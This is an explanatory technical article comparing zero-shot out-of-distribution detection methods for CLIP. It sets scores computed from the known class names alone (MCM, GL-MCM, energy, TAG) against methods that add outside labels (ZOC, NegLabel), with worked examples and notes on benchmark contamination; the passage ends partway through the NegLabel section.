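# Zero-shot out-of-distribution detection with CLIP: scores from the known class names alone, compared with methods that add outside labels

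## Classifying images with CLIP and recognising those outside the known classes

Zero-shot out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means spotting images that belong to none of the classes a user has named, without example images of those classes. Most work on it uses CLIP, a model released by OpenAI in 2021 that links images with text. CLIP can sort images into almost any set of categories given only their names, but it always returns one of those names, even when none fits. Researchers have built two families of detectors to address this. The first, whose leading example is maximum concept matching (MCM), uses only the image's similarity to the known names. The second adds text to represent everything else, and it tends to score better on the usual ImageNet tests. Researchers disagree about the size and cause of that advantage, and part of the disagreement depends on what counts as OOD and which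 images they test with.

### How CLIP picks a name

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's plain-language account, the task was to predict which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets had come with a given image. This training brings the vectors of matching images and texts closer together in direction and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

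The measure of "same direction" is cosine similarity. For an image $x$ and a text $t_i$, with image encoder $I$ and text encoder $T$, it is

$$s_i(x) = \frac{I(x)\cdot T(t_i)}{\|I(x)\|\,\|T(t_i)\|}$$

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their lengths do not affect it.

To build a classifier, the user puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a ...". For dogs and cats, CLIP compares the image with "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the closer text wins. Nobody has to collect or label pictures of either animal. To turn the similarities into something like probabilities over $K$ names, CLIP uses a softmax:

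$$p(y_k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_k(x)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j(x)/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, and a small value exaggerates differences between similarities.

The shares add up to 1 over the names on the list, and "none of these" gets no share. Suppose the image shows a teapot, and its similarity is 0.19 to the dog text and 0.17 to the cat text. With a temperature of 0.01 the softmax gives "dog" 88%. A real dog with similarities of 0.29 and 0.27 would get exactly the same 88%, because the softmax depends only on the differences. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is CLIP's.)

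OpenAI's researchers gave CLIP face photographs and a list of labels that mixed racial categories with terms such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP put people aged 0–20 under the offensive terms about 32.3% of the time. When the researchers added "child" to the list, the rate fell to about 8.7%. The model and the photographs were the same in both runs, so the change came entirely from the added label.

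### What counts as outside

In older work on image classifiers, an OOD image was roughly one that came from a different distribution than the training images. That definition makes little sense for CLIP, whose training data covered an enormous range of subjects. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead defines an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes that the user names. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MCM, uses the same definition. The classes that the user names are the in-distribution (ID) classes.

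So a photo of a sunflower is OOD when the list holds only dog breeds, although CLIP was presumably trained on many photos of sunflowers. If "sunflower" is added to the list, the same photo becomes ID. Image quality and style don't affect whether a photo is ID or OOD either, because *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for OOD detectors, points out that a blurry dog is still a dog.

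Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise a concern about this definition in a second survey, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*. CLIP has already learned about many of the categories used as unknowns in the tests, which may inflate the results. They call this information leakage and would prefer tests on specialised material such as pathology slides or satellite images. When the user's list determines what is OOD, prior exposure doesn't invalidate a test, but it does limit how far a good result on everyday photographs should carry over to subjects that CLIP barely knows. This limitation is probably greater for methods that have to name the unknown things in words.

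Miyai and colleagues call a method zero-shot only if it uses no ID images, either in training or when it runs. Even a few ID images kept only for reference make the method few-shot. A zero-shot method may still process the class names in any way, and it may train on another dataset. The rule covers only images gathered for the task at hand, so it doesn't apply to CLIP's own training, which certainly included images of dogs.

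### From a score to a detector

A detector uses a score $S(x)$, which is higher for images that seem to fit the list of known classes, and a threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) \geq \lambda$, the detector accepts the image and returns the class name CLIP scores as closest. Otherwise, it rejects the image as OOD.

A score is post-hoc if it comes from a trained model's outputs and leaves the model unchanged. An ID-only score is a post-hoc score that needs nothing beyond the similarities to the ID names. (Miyai and colleagues stretch "post-hoc" a little further, to cover a method called SeTAR that edits some of CLIP's weight matrices.)

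Ming and colleagues choose the threshold so that a high fraction of ID images, for example 95%, score above it. This requires ID images, which a benchmark provides, but a user with only a list of class names has no direct way to find the 95% point. The term "zero-shot" therefore fits the score better than it fits a finished detector.

FPR95 is one of two numbers that summarise how well a score works. It is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines it essentially this way. For example, with 100 ID images and 50 OOD images, the threshold is lowered until 95 of the ID images pass. If 20 of the OOD images also pass, FPR95 is 20/50, or 40%.

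AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two OOD images score 0.6 and 0.2. The ID image scores higher in five of the six ID–OOD pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scores give 50% and a perfect detector gives 100% (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*).

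AUROC and FPR95 can rank detectors differently. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, compared detectors for a conventional ImageNet classifier, using pictures of textures as the OOD images. A detector based on the classifier's highest softmax probability had an AUROC of 74.5%, slightly better than the 72.1% for a detector based on distance to each class's average features. Yet its FPR95 was much worse, at 82.7% against 52.2%. The rankings can differ because FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, set by the lowest-scoring ID images, while AUROC averages performance over all thresholds.

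Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their "FPR@95" is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. It isn't comparable with FPR95 as defined above. AUROC figures can still be compared, because Hendrycks and Gimpel show that swapping the positive class doesn't change AUROC.

### The test images

The main comparisons use ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset. It has 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals, and 50,000 validation images. For OOD images, many CLIP papers follow Huang and Li, who selected classes from iNaturalist, SUN and Places that seemed absent from ImageNet-1k and added the whole Textures dataset. These four are the usual test sets for far OOD, meaning images that plainly do not resemble the ID classes.

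Two sets provide near-OOD images, which closely resemble ID classes. Vaze and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, built one of them, SSB-hard, from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. ImageNet arranges its classes in a tree (an elephant is a placental, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal), and the length of the path between two classes measures how closely they are related. Vaze and colleagues added up the path lengths from each candidate class to all 1,000 ID classes and chose 1,000 candidates from those with the smallest totals. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly smaller version of SSB-hard.

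Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) introduced the other set, NINCO, in *In or Out?*. They checked every image themselves and removed any that showed even part of an ImageNet-1k object. Some decisions required knowledge of zoology, such as that a northern elephant seal falls outside the class "sea lion" and so can count as OOD. A Sumatran orangutan can't, because "orangutan" is one of the classes.

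They did this because the existing sets were flawed. They checked 400 random images from each of a dozen sets and counted how many actually showed an ID object. The last column below gives the results.

| Test set | What it shows | Images | Share with an ID object |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 kinds of plant | 10,000 | 2.5% |
| SUN | 50 nature-related scenes, such as forest and iceberg | 10,000 | no figure |
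| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 10,000 | 59.5% |
| Textures | 47 patterns, such as striped | 5,640 | 25.6% |
| SSB-hard | 980 ImageNet-21K classes | 49,000 | 41.6% |
| NINCO | 64 classes, checked by hand | 5,879 | none found |

If a flawless detector accepted the contaminated images in Places at the same 95% rate as other ID images, its FPR95 on Places would be about 57%. Ming and colleagues measured 44.7% for MCM with a base-size CLIP, so the flawless detector would appear worse than MCM. There is no contamination figure for SUN, but Huang and Li describe its coverage as similar to that of Places, and I would be surprised if it were clean.

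The contamination can make methods that add text look better than they are compared with ID-only scores, especially on Places. For example, Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet-1k has a class "hay". If a hayfield picture shows hay, an ID-only score that accepts it for that reason is marked wrong, while a detector that rejects it because "hayfield" is among its added labels is marked right. Contamination also obscures differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Places, the false positive rate improved by 19.6% for one conventional detector and by 26.3% for another.

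The labels "near" and "far" are partly conventions. Zhang and colleagues found ImageNet's 1,000 classes too diverse for a split by meaning, so they split the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Li and colleagues do split by meaning, and they list iNaturalist as near. A set can also look hard because many of its images are mislabelled, which must account for some of SSB-hard's difficulty. NINCO doesn't have that problem, so it is better evidence on near OOD. The older sets are still in use, though. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) tests on SSB-hard, iNaturalist and Textures as well as NINCO.

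### Methods with and without OOD prompts

Miyai and colleagues sort CLIP-based detectors by whether they use ID images, whether they involve any training, and whether they add OOD prompts. An OOD prompt represents what lies outside the ID classes, and can be a dictionary word, a generated class name or a learned vector.

Among the zero-shot methods that need no training, MCM uses no OOD prompts and scores an image by the softmax probability of its best-matching ID name. GL-MCM adds a similar score for local regions of the image. ZeroOE, the earliest method to add outside labels, gives CLIP the names of possible OOD classes, which a user would seldom know in advance. Later methods find substitutes for these names. NegLabel searches large text databases for words that lie far from the ID names, EOE uses a large language model to suggest classes, and ZOC generates candidate names from the image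 itself.

Other methods require training. CLIPN is still zero-shot, but it trains an extra text encoder on a separate set of captioned images to represent what a picture does not show. LoCoOp and NegPrompt are few-shot methods that learn from a few ID images. LoCoOp learns the vectors around each class name and adds no OOD prompts, while NegPrompt learns negative prompts.

Li and colleagues divide the field differently, by whether a method has OOD images and OOD texts to work with. They count ZOC and EOE as requiring training, while Miyai and colleagues count both as training-free. Li and colleagues seem to be right about ZOC, since Ming and colleagues also describe it as training an extra text decoder on top of CLIP's image encoder. But both surveys describe EOE as prompting a language model for names, and neither describes a training step. The surveys agree on which of the methods named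 here add text for the unknown classes and which rely on the ID names alone.

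## Scores computed from the known class names alone

MCM reuses the softmax that CLIP already computes when it classifies an image. Ming and colleagues use the template "this is a photo of a ..." for each of the $K$ class names and take the largest softmax share as the image's score:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{\exp(s_i(x)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j(x)/\tau)}$$

This score takes almost no computation beyond ordinary CLIP classification, and its only setting is the temperature $\tau$. CLIP usually classifies at $\tau = 0.01$, but Ming and colleagues use $\tau = 1$ for MCM, which changes what the score measures.

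### What MCM measures at temperature 1

CLIP's similarities between images and class names mostly fall between 0.1 and 0.3, so they differ from one another by 0.2 at most. This allows a simple approximation. Let $\bar{s}$ be the image's average similarity to all $K$ names, and $s_{\max}$ its highest. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $e^{\bar{s}}$ leaves the score unchanged and makes every exponent a small number, and for small $u$, $e^u$ is about $1+u$. The numerator becomes $1 + s_{\max} - \bar{s}$. The denominator becomes $K + \sum_j (s_j - \bar{s})$, which is just $K$, because deviations from an average cancel out. So at temperature 1

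$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + s_{\max} - \bar{s}\right)$$

MCM measures how far the best-matching name's similarity to the image exceeds the average over all the known names. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, derive the same result for any high temperature. They call this difference "sharpness" and the best similarity itself "level". Replacing MCM with the difference $s_{\max} - \bar{s}$ changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points on all their core benchmarks.

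The formula also explains why MCM scores are so small. With 100 ID names, Ming and colleagues found a 95% threshold of about 0.011. An image gets that score when its similarity to the best-matching name is about 0.1 above its average similarity to all the names, since (1 + 0.1)/100 = 0.011. With 1,000 names, the same match would score 0.0011. These scores are useless as probabilities, but detection depends only on their order.

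The overall level of the similarities doesn't affect the score, which is why the teapot and the real dog in the earlier example both got 88%. Ming and colleagues describe MCM as a distance from the image to the closest class text. At temperature 1 that description is loose, because an image can be far from every text and still score high if one text is clearly closer than the rest.

### An example with ten names

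Suppose the list has ten names, one of which is "dog". The table gives invented similarities for three images and the resulting scores. The cluttered image contains none of the ten things but vaguely resembles all of them. The last column is the energy score, which is explained later.

| Image | Best name | Other nine | MCM, temperature 1 | MCM, temperature 0.01 | Energy, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
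| Dog | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.1084 | 0.999 | 2.492 |
| Wolf | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.1074 | 0.997 | 2.491 |
| Cluttered scene | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.1018 | 0.451 | 2.555 |

The cluttered scene and the dog have the same highest similarity to a class name, so that value alone can't distinguish them. MCM gives the scene a lower score because the scene's other similarities are nearly as high as its highest. The approximation gives 0.1081 for the dog, 0.1072 for the wolf and 0.1018 for the scene, close to the exact values.

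MCM doesn't flag the wolf as out-of-distribution, because the wolf looks a lot like a dog and not much like anything else on the list, just as a real dog does. A dog in an unusual pose might have a best similarity of 0.25 and score 0.1065, below the wolf. Any threshold low enough to accept that dog also accepts the wolf. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because the wolf still ranks just behind the typical dog.

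How often MCM accepts OOD images that resemble a known class depends on how close the resemblance is. In one test, Ming and colleagues used ten ID classes, including Swiss mountain dog and horse, and OOD images from 20 related classes, including timber wolf and zebra. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, MCM accepted 5.00% of the OOD images. When they swapped the two sets, it accepted 12.91%. MCM can therefore detect lookalikes when the list of class names is short and the names are dissimilar.

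MCM mostly fails at near-OOD detection when it uses the 1,000 ImageNet names. In *SeTAR*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured an FPR95 of 89.28% and an AUROC of 63.88% for MCM on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set from ImageNet-21K. Mislabelled images account for some of this error, but a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of only about 40% on the same images.

### The highest similarity without the softmax

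A simpler score is the highest cosine similarity, $s_{\max}$. The equivalent score for ordinary image classifiers is MaxLogit, the highest logit. A logit is a classifier's raw output for a class before the softmax. CLIP's logits are its cosine similarities multiplied by a constant, so MaxLogit and $s_{\max}$ rank images identically, whatever the temperature.

Ming and colleagues compared this score with MCM using CLIP-B/16, the base-size CLIP that divides images into 16-by-16-pixel patches. The table gives the average FPR95 over the four far-OOD sets.

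| ID classes | Maximum cosine similarity | MCM |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| Oxford Pets | 0.14% | 1.70% |
| Food-101 | 2.37% | 1.86% |
| ImageNet-10 | 2.22% | 0.33% |
| ImageNet-20 | 13.93% | 2.60% |
| ImageNet-1k | 69.08% | 42.74% |

On ImageNet-1k, the softmax lowers error by 26 points and helps on all four OOD sets. The smallest drop is on Places, from 63.67% to 44.69%. Ming and colleagues also prove that, under an assumption about OOD images, the softmax lowers the false positive rate once the temperature is high enough. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, which is that MaxLogit ignores every name except the best one, while MCM's denominator uses them all.

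The raw maximum similarity does slightly better than MCM on Stanford Cars and clearly better on Oxford Pets, though both scores are nearly perfect there. The Pets names are all cat and dog breeds, so a photo of any pet is fairly similar to every name, which makes both its average and maximum similarity high, while a photo of a forest is similar to none of them. This difference in overall level is enough to separate the two photos, but MCM subtracts most of it.

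De la Jara and colleagues found a much larger reversal on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, where MCM had an FPR95 of 23% and MaxLogit had 2%. Ming and colleagues tested MCM on CUB-200 but didn't compare it with the raw maximum there. MCM also performed close to chance when the ID images were satellite tiles or line drawings, which CLIP doesn't clearly match to any of the class texts.

The number of names also matters. With 1,000 varied names, almost any image will be moderately similar to at least one of them, so a high maximum similarity is weaker evidence that the image belongs to a known class. When De la Jara and colleagues tested random subsets of the ImageNet classes, MaxLogit, which uses the raw maximum, fell further behind MCM as the list grew. MCM generally seems to work better with a long, varied list, and MaxLogit with a narrow list of closely related names.

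A detector can also use both kinds of evidence. De la Jara and colleagues converted MCM, a level score and a sharpness score into percentiles among unlabelled ID images, then took the lowest of the three, so an image has to look ordinary on all three scores to pass. Average FPR95 across their datasets fell from 42.6% with MCM alone to 30.5% with the combination. The method needs ID images, so it isn't zero-shot in the sense used here. It also uses some evidence from patches of the image, so the improvement can't be attributed to level alone.

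### Energy and entropy

The energy score adds up the exponentials of all the similarities and takes the logarithm:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \tau \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s_j(x)/\tau)$$

*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) gives the same formula, without the temperature, for ordinary image classifiers. At temperature 1, the approximation used for MCM gives an energy of $\log K + \bar{s}$, so energy ranks images almost entirely by their average similarity. This ranking works poorly in the ten-name example, where the cluttered scene gets the highest energy of the three.

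Energy, MaxLogit and MCM can all be written using the highest score, $s_{\max}$, and a crowding term, $c = \tau \log \sum_j \exp((s_j - s_{\max})/\tau)$, which is large when many names score close to the best one. Energy equals $s_{\max} + c$, so crowding raises it. MaxLogit is $s_{\max}$ alone. MCM ranks images by $-c$, so crowding lowers it. The best choice varies among ordinary image classifiers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) reports that, of the three, energy did best on a MobileNetV3 and MaxLogit did best on a Swin Transformer.

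With CLIP and ImageNet-1k, penalising crowding works better. Liu and Zach ran all these scores on the same models in *TAG*. Their OOD sets were OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O, so the averages below aren't comparable with the 42.74% above. ViT-B/16 is the base-size model, and ViT-L/14 is larger.

| Score | FPR95, ViT-B/16 | FPR95, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, temperature 0.01 | 79.1% | 75.6% |
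| MaxLogit | 68.0% | 63.9% |
| Softmax maximum, temperature 0.01 | 59.4% | 50.9% |
| MCM, temperature 1 | 51.9% | 46.9% |
| GEN, temperature 0.01 | 50.1% | 42.3% |

Tables in this field often list a much better energy result, 35.92% with CLIP-B/16. That figure comes from a classifier that Ming and colleagues trained on ImageNet images, so it does not measure how well energy works as a zero-shot score.

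GEN, the best score in the table, is a modified form of entropy computed from only the 100 largest softmax probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly the softmax spreads probability over the class names, and a detector treats an even spread as a sign of OOD. Plain entropy did far worse when Ming and colleagues tried it on ImageNet-1k, with an FPR95 of 92.37%. They also tried the variance of the similarities (78.11%) and the gap between the top two names (89.19%).

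The entropy figure is hard to reconcile with the variance figure. At temperature 1, entropy is approximately $\log K$ minus half the variance, so the two scores should rank images almost identically. They do in *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023), where versions of the two that also use image patches scored 79.95% and 80.50%. Ming and colleagues may have computed entropy at another temperature. Either way, 92.37% is weak evidence against entropy in general, because GEN does well.

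The gap between the top two scores fails because ImageNet has many closely related classes, including more than a hundred dog breeds. For an in-distribution image, the second-best class name therefore often scores almost as high as the best one.

### The same name at different temperatures

Close runners-up also explain much of the temperature's effect on MCM, which measures the top class's lead over its nearest rivals at a low temperature and over the whole list at a high one. Suppose a husky photo has a similarity of 0.30 to two breed names and 0.18 to the other 998 names. At a temperature of 0.01, the two breeds split the softmax between them, and the score is about 0.50 instead of the 0.99 it would be if only one breed had a similarity of 0.30. At a temperature of 1, the second breed barely changes the score.

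Ming and colleagues found similar performance at temperatures from 0.5 to 100. The approximation predicts this, because once the temperature is high enough, raising it further shrinks the differences between scores without changing their order. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on that order, so the lower scores that a small temperature gives to cluttered images (0.451 against 0.999 in the example) do not by themselves improve either metric.

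Lowering the softmax temperature to 0.01 changes how the score ranks images. In Liu and Zach's ImageNet-1k tests, the softmax maximum had an FPR95 between 4 and 10 points higher at 0.01 than at 1 on all five CLIP models. Some published improvements over MCM are no larger than that. A new method reported to beat MCM by seven points may be no better than MCM at temperature 1 if the comparison ran MCM at 0.01.

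Papers don't always state the temperature clearly. Liu and Zach define MCM as the softmax maximum at temperature 1, but the caption of their CIFAR-100 results gives 0.01 for all methods. The softmax and MCM rows differ, so the caption is presumably wrong about one of them. Li, Xiong and colleagues report a temperature of 1 for "scaled" logits and call it equivalent to 100 for "unscaled" ones, which is confusing because CLIP normally scales similarities up by about 100. Their run of MCM gave 43.09%, close to the original 42.74%, so they probably used the original setting.

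*Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) keeps the temperature at 1, while *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) varies it by dataset. A user with only a list of class names would have no obvious way to choose a dataset-specific value.

### GL-MCM and objects that fill only part of the image

MCM uses a single vector for the whole image, which mixes everything in view. As a result, it may reject ID images that also show other objects or people. Most ImageNet photos of stretchers, for instance, also show people, so the vector represents the stretcher less strongly.

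GL-MCM, short for global-local MCM, adds a score for individual patches. CLIP-B/16 produces a 14-by-14 grid of patch features before it combines them into one vector. Miyai, Yu and colleagues skip the combining step and project each patch feature into the space that CLIP's texts occupy. They can then compare every patch $x_p$ with every ID name:

$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}}(x) = S_{\text{MCM}}(x) + \lambda \max_{i,p} \frac{\exp(s_i(x_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j(x_p)/\tau)}$$

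Here $\lambda$ is a weight, not the threshold. One patch that clearly matches one name is enough for a high local score. GL-MCM is still an ID-only score, because it uses no text beyond the ID names.

On ImageNet-1k with CLIP-B/16, adding the local score reduced average FPR95 from 42.74% to 35.25%, while AUROC rose only from 90.77% to 91.51%. The largest gain was on iNaturalist, where FPR95 fell from 30.91% to 17.42%. On Textures, FPR95 improved slightly but AUROC got slightly worse. The local score performs poorly by itself, with an average FPR95 of 73.59%. This is unsurprising, since 196 patches and 1,000 names create many chances for an accidental match.

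Miyai, Yu and colleagues also built two tests, one from MS-COCO and one from Pascal-VOC, in which every ID image contains an object from one ID class and at least one OOD object. GL-MCM reduced FPR95 from 73.96% to 62.21% on the MS-COCO test and from 38.88% to 31.12% on the Pascal-VOC test. They set $\lambda$ to 1 for these tests and 0.5 for ImageNet, where the main object usually dominates the image. The exact weight doesn't seem critical on ImageNet, since Li, Xiong and colleagues cite an earlier result with equal weights and an FPR95 of 35.47%.

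The choice of image encoder matters more. With a ResNet-50 encoder, GL-MCM's gain on iNaturalist disappeared and results on Textures improved by 14 points. With the larger ViT-L/14, Li, Xiong and colleagues found GL-MCM worse than MCM on ImageNet-1k, at 40.65% against 37.19%. Looking at patches is probably useful when ID objects are small or share the image with other objects, but it doesn't improve detection with every CLIP model.

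### Rewording the names and editing the model

The wording around a class name affects its text vector, so averaging the vectors from several wordings can make a score less dependent on any one of them. Ming and colleagues averaged the vectors from five templates, such as "a blurry photo of a ...", which reduced MCM's FPR95 from 38.17% to 35.23% with the larger CLIP. A set of 80 templates did slightly worse than the five.

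TAG averages scores instead of text vectors. Liu and Zach randomly shuffle the words of "a photo of a ..." while keeping the class name intact, which produces prompts such as "china cabinet of a a photo". They compute the score for each of ten shuffled versions and take the average. The method needs no images or outside labels, so TAG with MCM is still ID-only.

TAG works well on CIFAR-100, where it lowered MCM's average FPR95 over three CLIP models from 82.02% to 68.05%. On ImageNet-1k it made MCM worse, raising FPR95 from 54.83% to 59.34%. Liu and Zach suspect that the 1,000 ImageNet text vectors aren't distinct enough, since the matrix of these vectors generally has a rank below 710. The rank is weak evidence for this, because CLIP-B/16's vectors have only 512 entries and no set of names could give that model a rank above 512. Their test on 100 ImageNet classes is stronger evidence. TAG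 improved MCM there, from 39.33% to 36.06%, which suggests that the length of the list matters.

SeTAR uses the same class names but edits CLIP's weights. It splits one weight matrix in each layer into components and deletes some of the smallest. To choose how many, it goes through the layers one at a time and tries deleting between 0 and 40% of the components in each. MCM or GL-MCM then runs on the edited model. On ImageNet-1k, this reduced MCM's FPR95 from 43.09% to 40.24% and GL-MCM's from 35.29% to 33.12%, with almost no change in classification accuracy.

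The survey by Miyai and colleagues lists SeTAR as zero-shot, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's own rule against using ID images. SeTAR's search chooses how much to delete by measuring a loss on ID validation images. The search involves no training in the usual sense, but a user with only class names couldn't run it. SeTAR's gain of about three points therefore shows what a few ID images can add, and shouldn't be counted as a gain for scoring from class names alone.

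### Neutral prompts

Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add neutral prompts that name no particular object, such as "a large photo of the scene we live in". They call these prompts "agents" and generally use as many as there are ID names. The prompts go into the softmax denominator, but only an ID name can supply the maximum. At temperature 1, the average that MCM subtracts now covers both the ID names and the neutral prompts, so an image scores lower if it resembles the neutral prompts.

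A score that adds a neutral prompt is no longer ID-only. The prompt doesn't name an unknown class, but it represents what lies outside the list of known classes and takes a share of the softmax, so it is an OOD prompt. For example, the prompt about a scene did best when the OOD images came from SUN, a dataset of scenes.

On ImageNet-1k the method had an average FPR95 of 32.79%, against 42.82% for MCM in the same comparison. The neutral prompts may not account for all of the difference, because Lee and colleagues also use the class names without a template. The largest gain was on Places, where contamination can make methods that add text look better than they are.

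Average FPR95 differed by 19.95 points between the best and worst neutral prompts that Lee and colleagues tried. If the best prompt gave the 32.79%, the worst would have given about 53%, much worse than plain MCM. Users have to choose the text that describes the unknown without seeing the OOD images, and a poor choice can raise FPR95 by more than a good one lowers it.

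## Methods that add labels from outside the known classes

An ID-only score accepts the wolf photo in the earlier example because it looks more like a dog than like anything else on the list. A detector that also compares the photo with the word "wolf" finds a better match and can treat that as a sign that the image is OOD, but the hard part is knowing which words to add.

### Adding outside names to the softmax

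Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave CLIP the true names of the OOD classes along with the ID names. They took the softmax over both lists and used the ID names' total share as the score. With $K$ ID names and $M$ OOD prompts, where $\tilde{s}_j(x)$ is the image's similarity to the $j$-th OOD prompt, the score is

$$S_{\text{sum}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(s_i(x)/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(s_i(x)/\tau)+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(\tilde{s}_j(x)/\tau)}$$

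With no OOD prompts, every image would score exactly 1.

The table continues the ten-name example at a temperature of 0.01, with invented similarities. The nine other ID names have a similarity of 0.18 to every photo. In the last column, 100 unrelated words, each with a similarity of 0.16, replace "wolf".

| Photo | "dog" | "wolf" | Score with "wolf" added | Score with 100 unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
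| Dog | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| Dog in an unusual pose | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.953 | 0.988 |
| Wolf | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.018 | 0.995 |

Adding "wolf" clearly separates the wolf from both dogs, which MCM couldn't do. The unrelated words don't help, and the wolf again scores above the dog in the unusual pose. A long list of OOD prompts won't help detect this wolf unless one of them matches the photo about as well as "dog" does.

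At this temperature the score depends almost entirely on the best match in each list. If $s_{\text{in}}$ is the highest similarity to a known class name and $s_{\text{out}}$ is the highest similarity to an outside label, the score is roughly $1/(1+\exp((s_{\text{out}}-s_{\text{in}})/\tau))$. For the wolf, the similarity to "wolf" is 0.04 higher than the similarity to "dog", which gives $1/(1+e^4)$, or 0.018.

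A label this close to an ID class can also cause mistakes. A husky with a similarity of 0.26 to "dog" and 0.28 to "wolf" would score 0.12, and the detector would probably reject it. The detector could also wrongly accept the cluttered scene from the earlier example, which had a similarity of 0.27 to one ID name and 0.25 to each of the other nine. If its similarity to "wolf" is also 0.25, it scores 0.942, almost as high as the dogs, because the ID names' shares add up. MCM ranked that scene last, but this score can reject it only if one of the added labels describes the scene.

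MCM does better on ImageNet-1k at temperature 1 than at 0.01, but the summed score needs a low temperature. Under the approximation used for MCM, the summed score at temperature 1 ranks images by their average similarity to the ID names minus their average similarity to the OOD prompts. One perfect match among thousands of prompts hardly changes an average. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, ran the score on ImageNet-1k with the true OOD names and got an average FPR95 of 64.20% at temperature 1 and 14.69% at 0.01.

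Fort and colleagues tested added labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny photos in 10 and 100 classes. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, AUROC was 69.49% using the ID names alone and 94.68% after they added the ten CIFAR-10 names. With the sets swapped, it rose from 89.17% to 94.68%. The two results with added names must match, because swapping the sets only changes each score to one minus its original value. When the OOD images were photos of house numbers, adding the single word "number" to the CIFAR-100 names raised AUROC from 93.05% to 99.67%.

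They had in mind users who know the names of the outside classes but have no pictures of them. This can happen, for example, when a wildlife camera often photographs hikers. The later methods have to guess the names.

### Words generated from the image

In *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021) built ZOC's text decoder to describe an image from its vector, one word at a time. They started from BERT, a language model, and trained it on the captioned photos in MS-COCO.

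ZOC keeps the 35 most probable words at each position in the caption, because the single best caption would supply too few different words. It uses all of these words as OOD prompts. Its score is their total softmax probability, which equals one minus the summed score above, so a high score indicates OOD.

ZOC can detect an out-of-distribution image even when its decoder doesn't produce the correct label. In one example, the ID names are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog, and the image shows a boat. The decoder doesn't produce "boat", but its other words match the image better than the six ID names do, so ZOC flags the image as out-of-distribution.

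The decoder also generates words for ID images, however, and these can be near-synonyms of the ID name. Esmaeilpour and colleagues show an image of the ID class "espresso" that ZOC wrongly flagged as OOD because "coffee" took much of the softmax. ZOC can also miss an OOD image when an ID name takes more of the softmax than the generated words, as "frying pan" did for a photo of guacamole.

They also argue that filler words can stay in the list without affecting AUROC, since every caption contains them. This isn't strictly true, because the share those words take varies from image to image.

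Synonyms are a bigger problem when the ID names are very specific. Jiang and colleagues rebuilt ZOC for ImageNet-1k, replacing the original decoder with LLaVA, a model that can describe images. LLaVA would write "dog" where the ID name was "Alaskan Malamute", so they had ChatGPT remove words too similar to the ID names. The rebuilt version still did far worse than MCM. Its result is weak evidence about ZOC's own decoder because the two versions differ so much, but any method that describes the image first will have to deal with synonyms.

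### Words mined from a dictionary

Jiang and colleagues introduced NegLabel, which uses one fixed list of negative labels for all images. The candidates for this list are the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large database of English words. Jiang and colleagues leave out other words because most either have a related noun or adjective or don't stand for anything specific.

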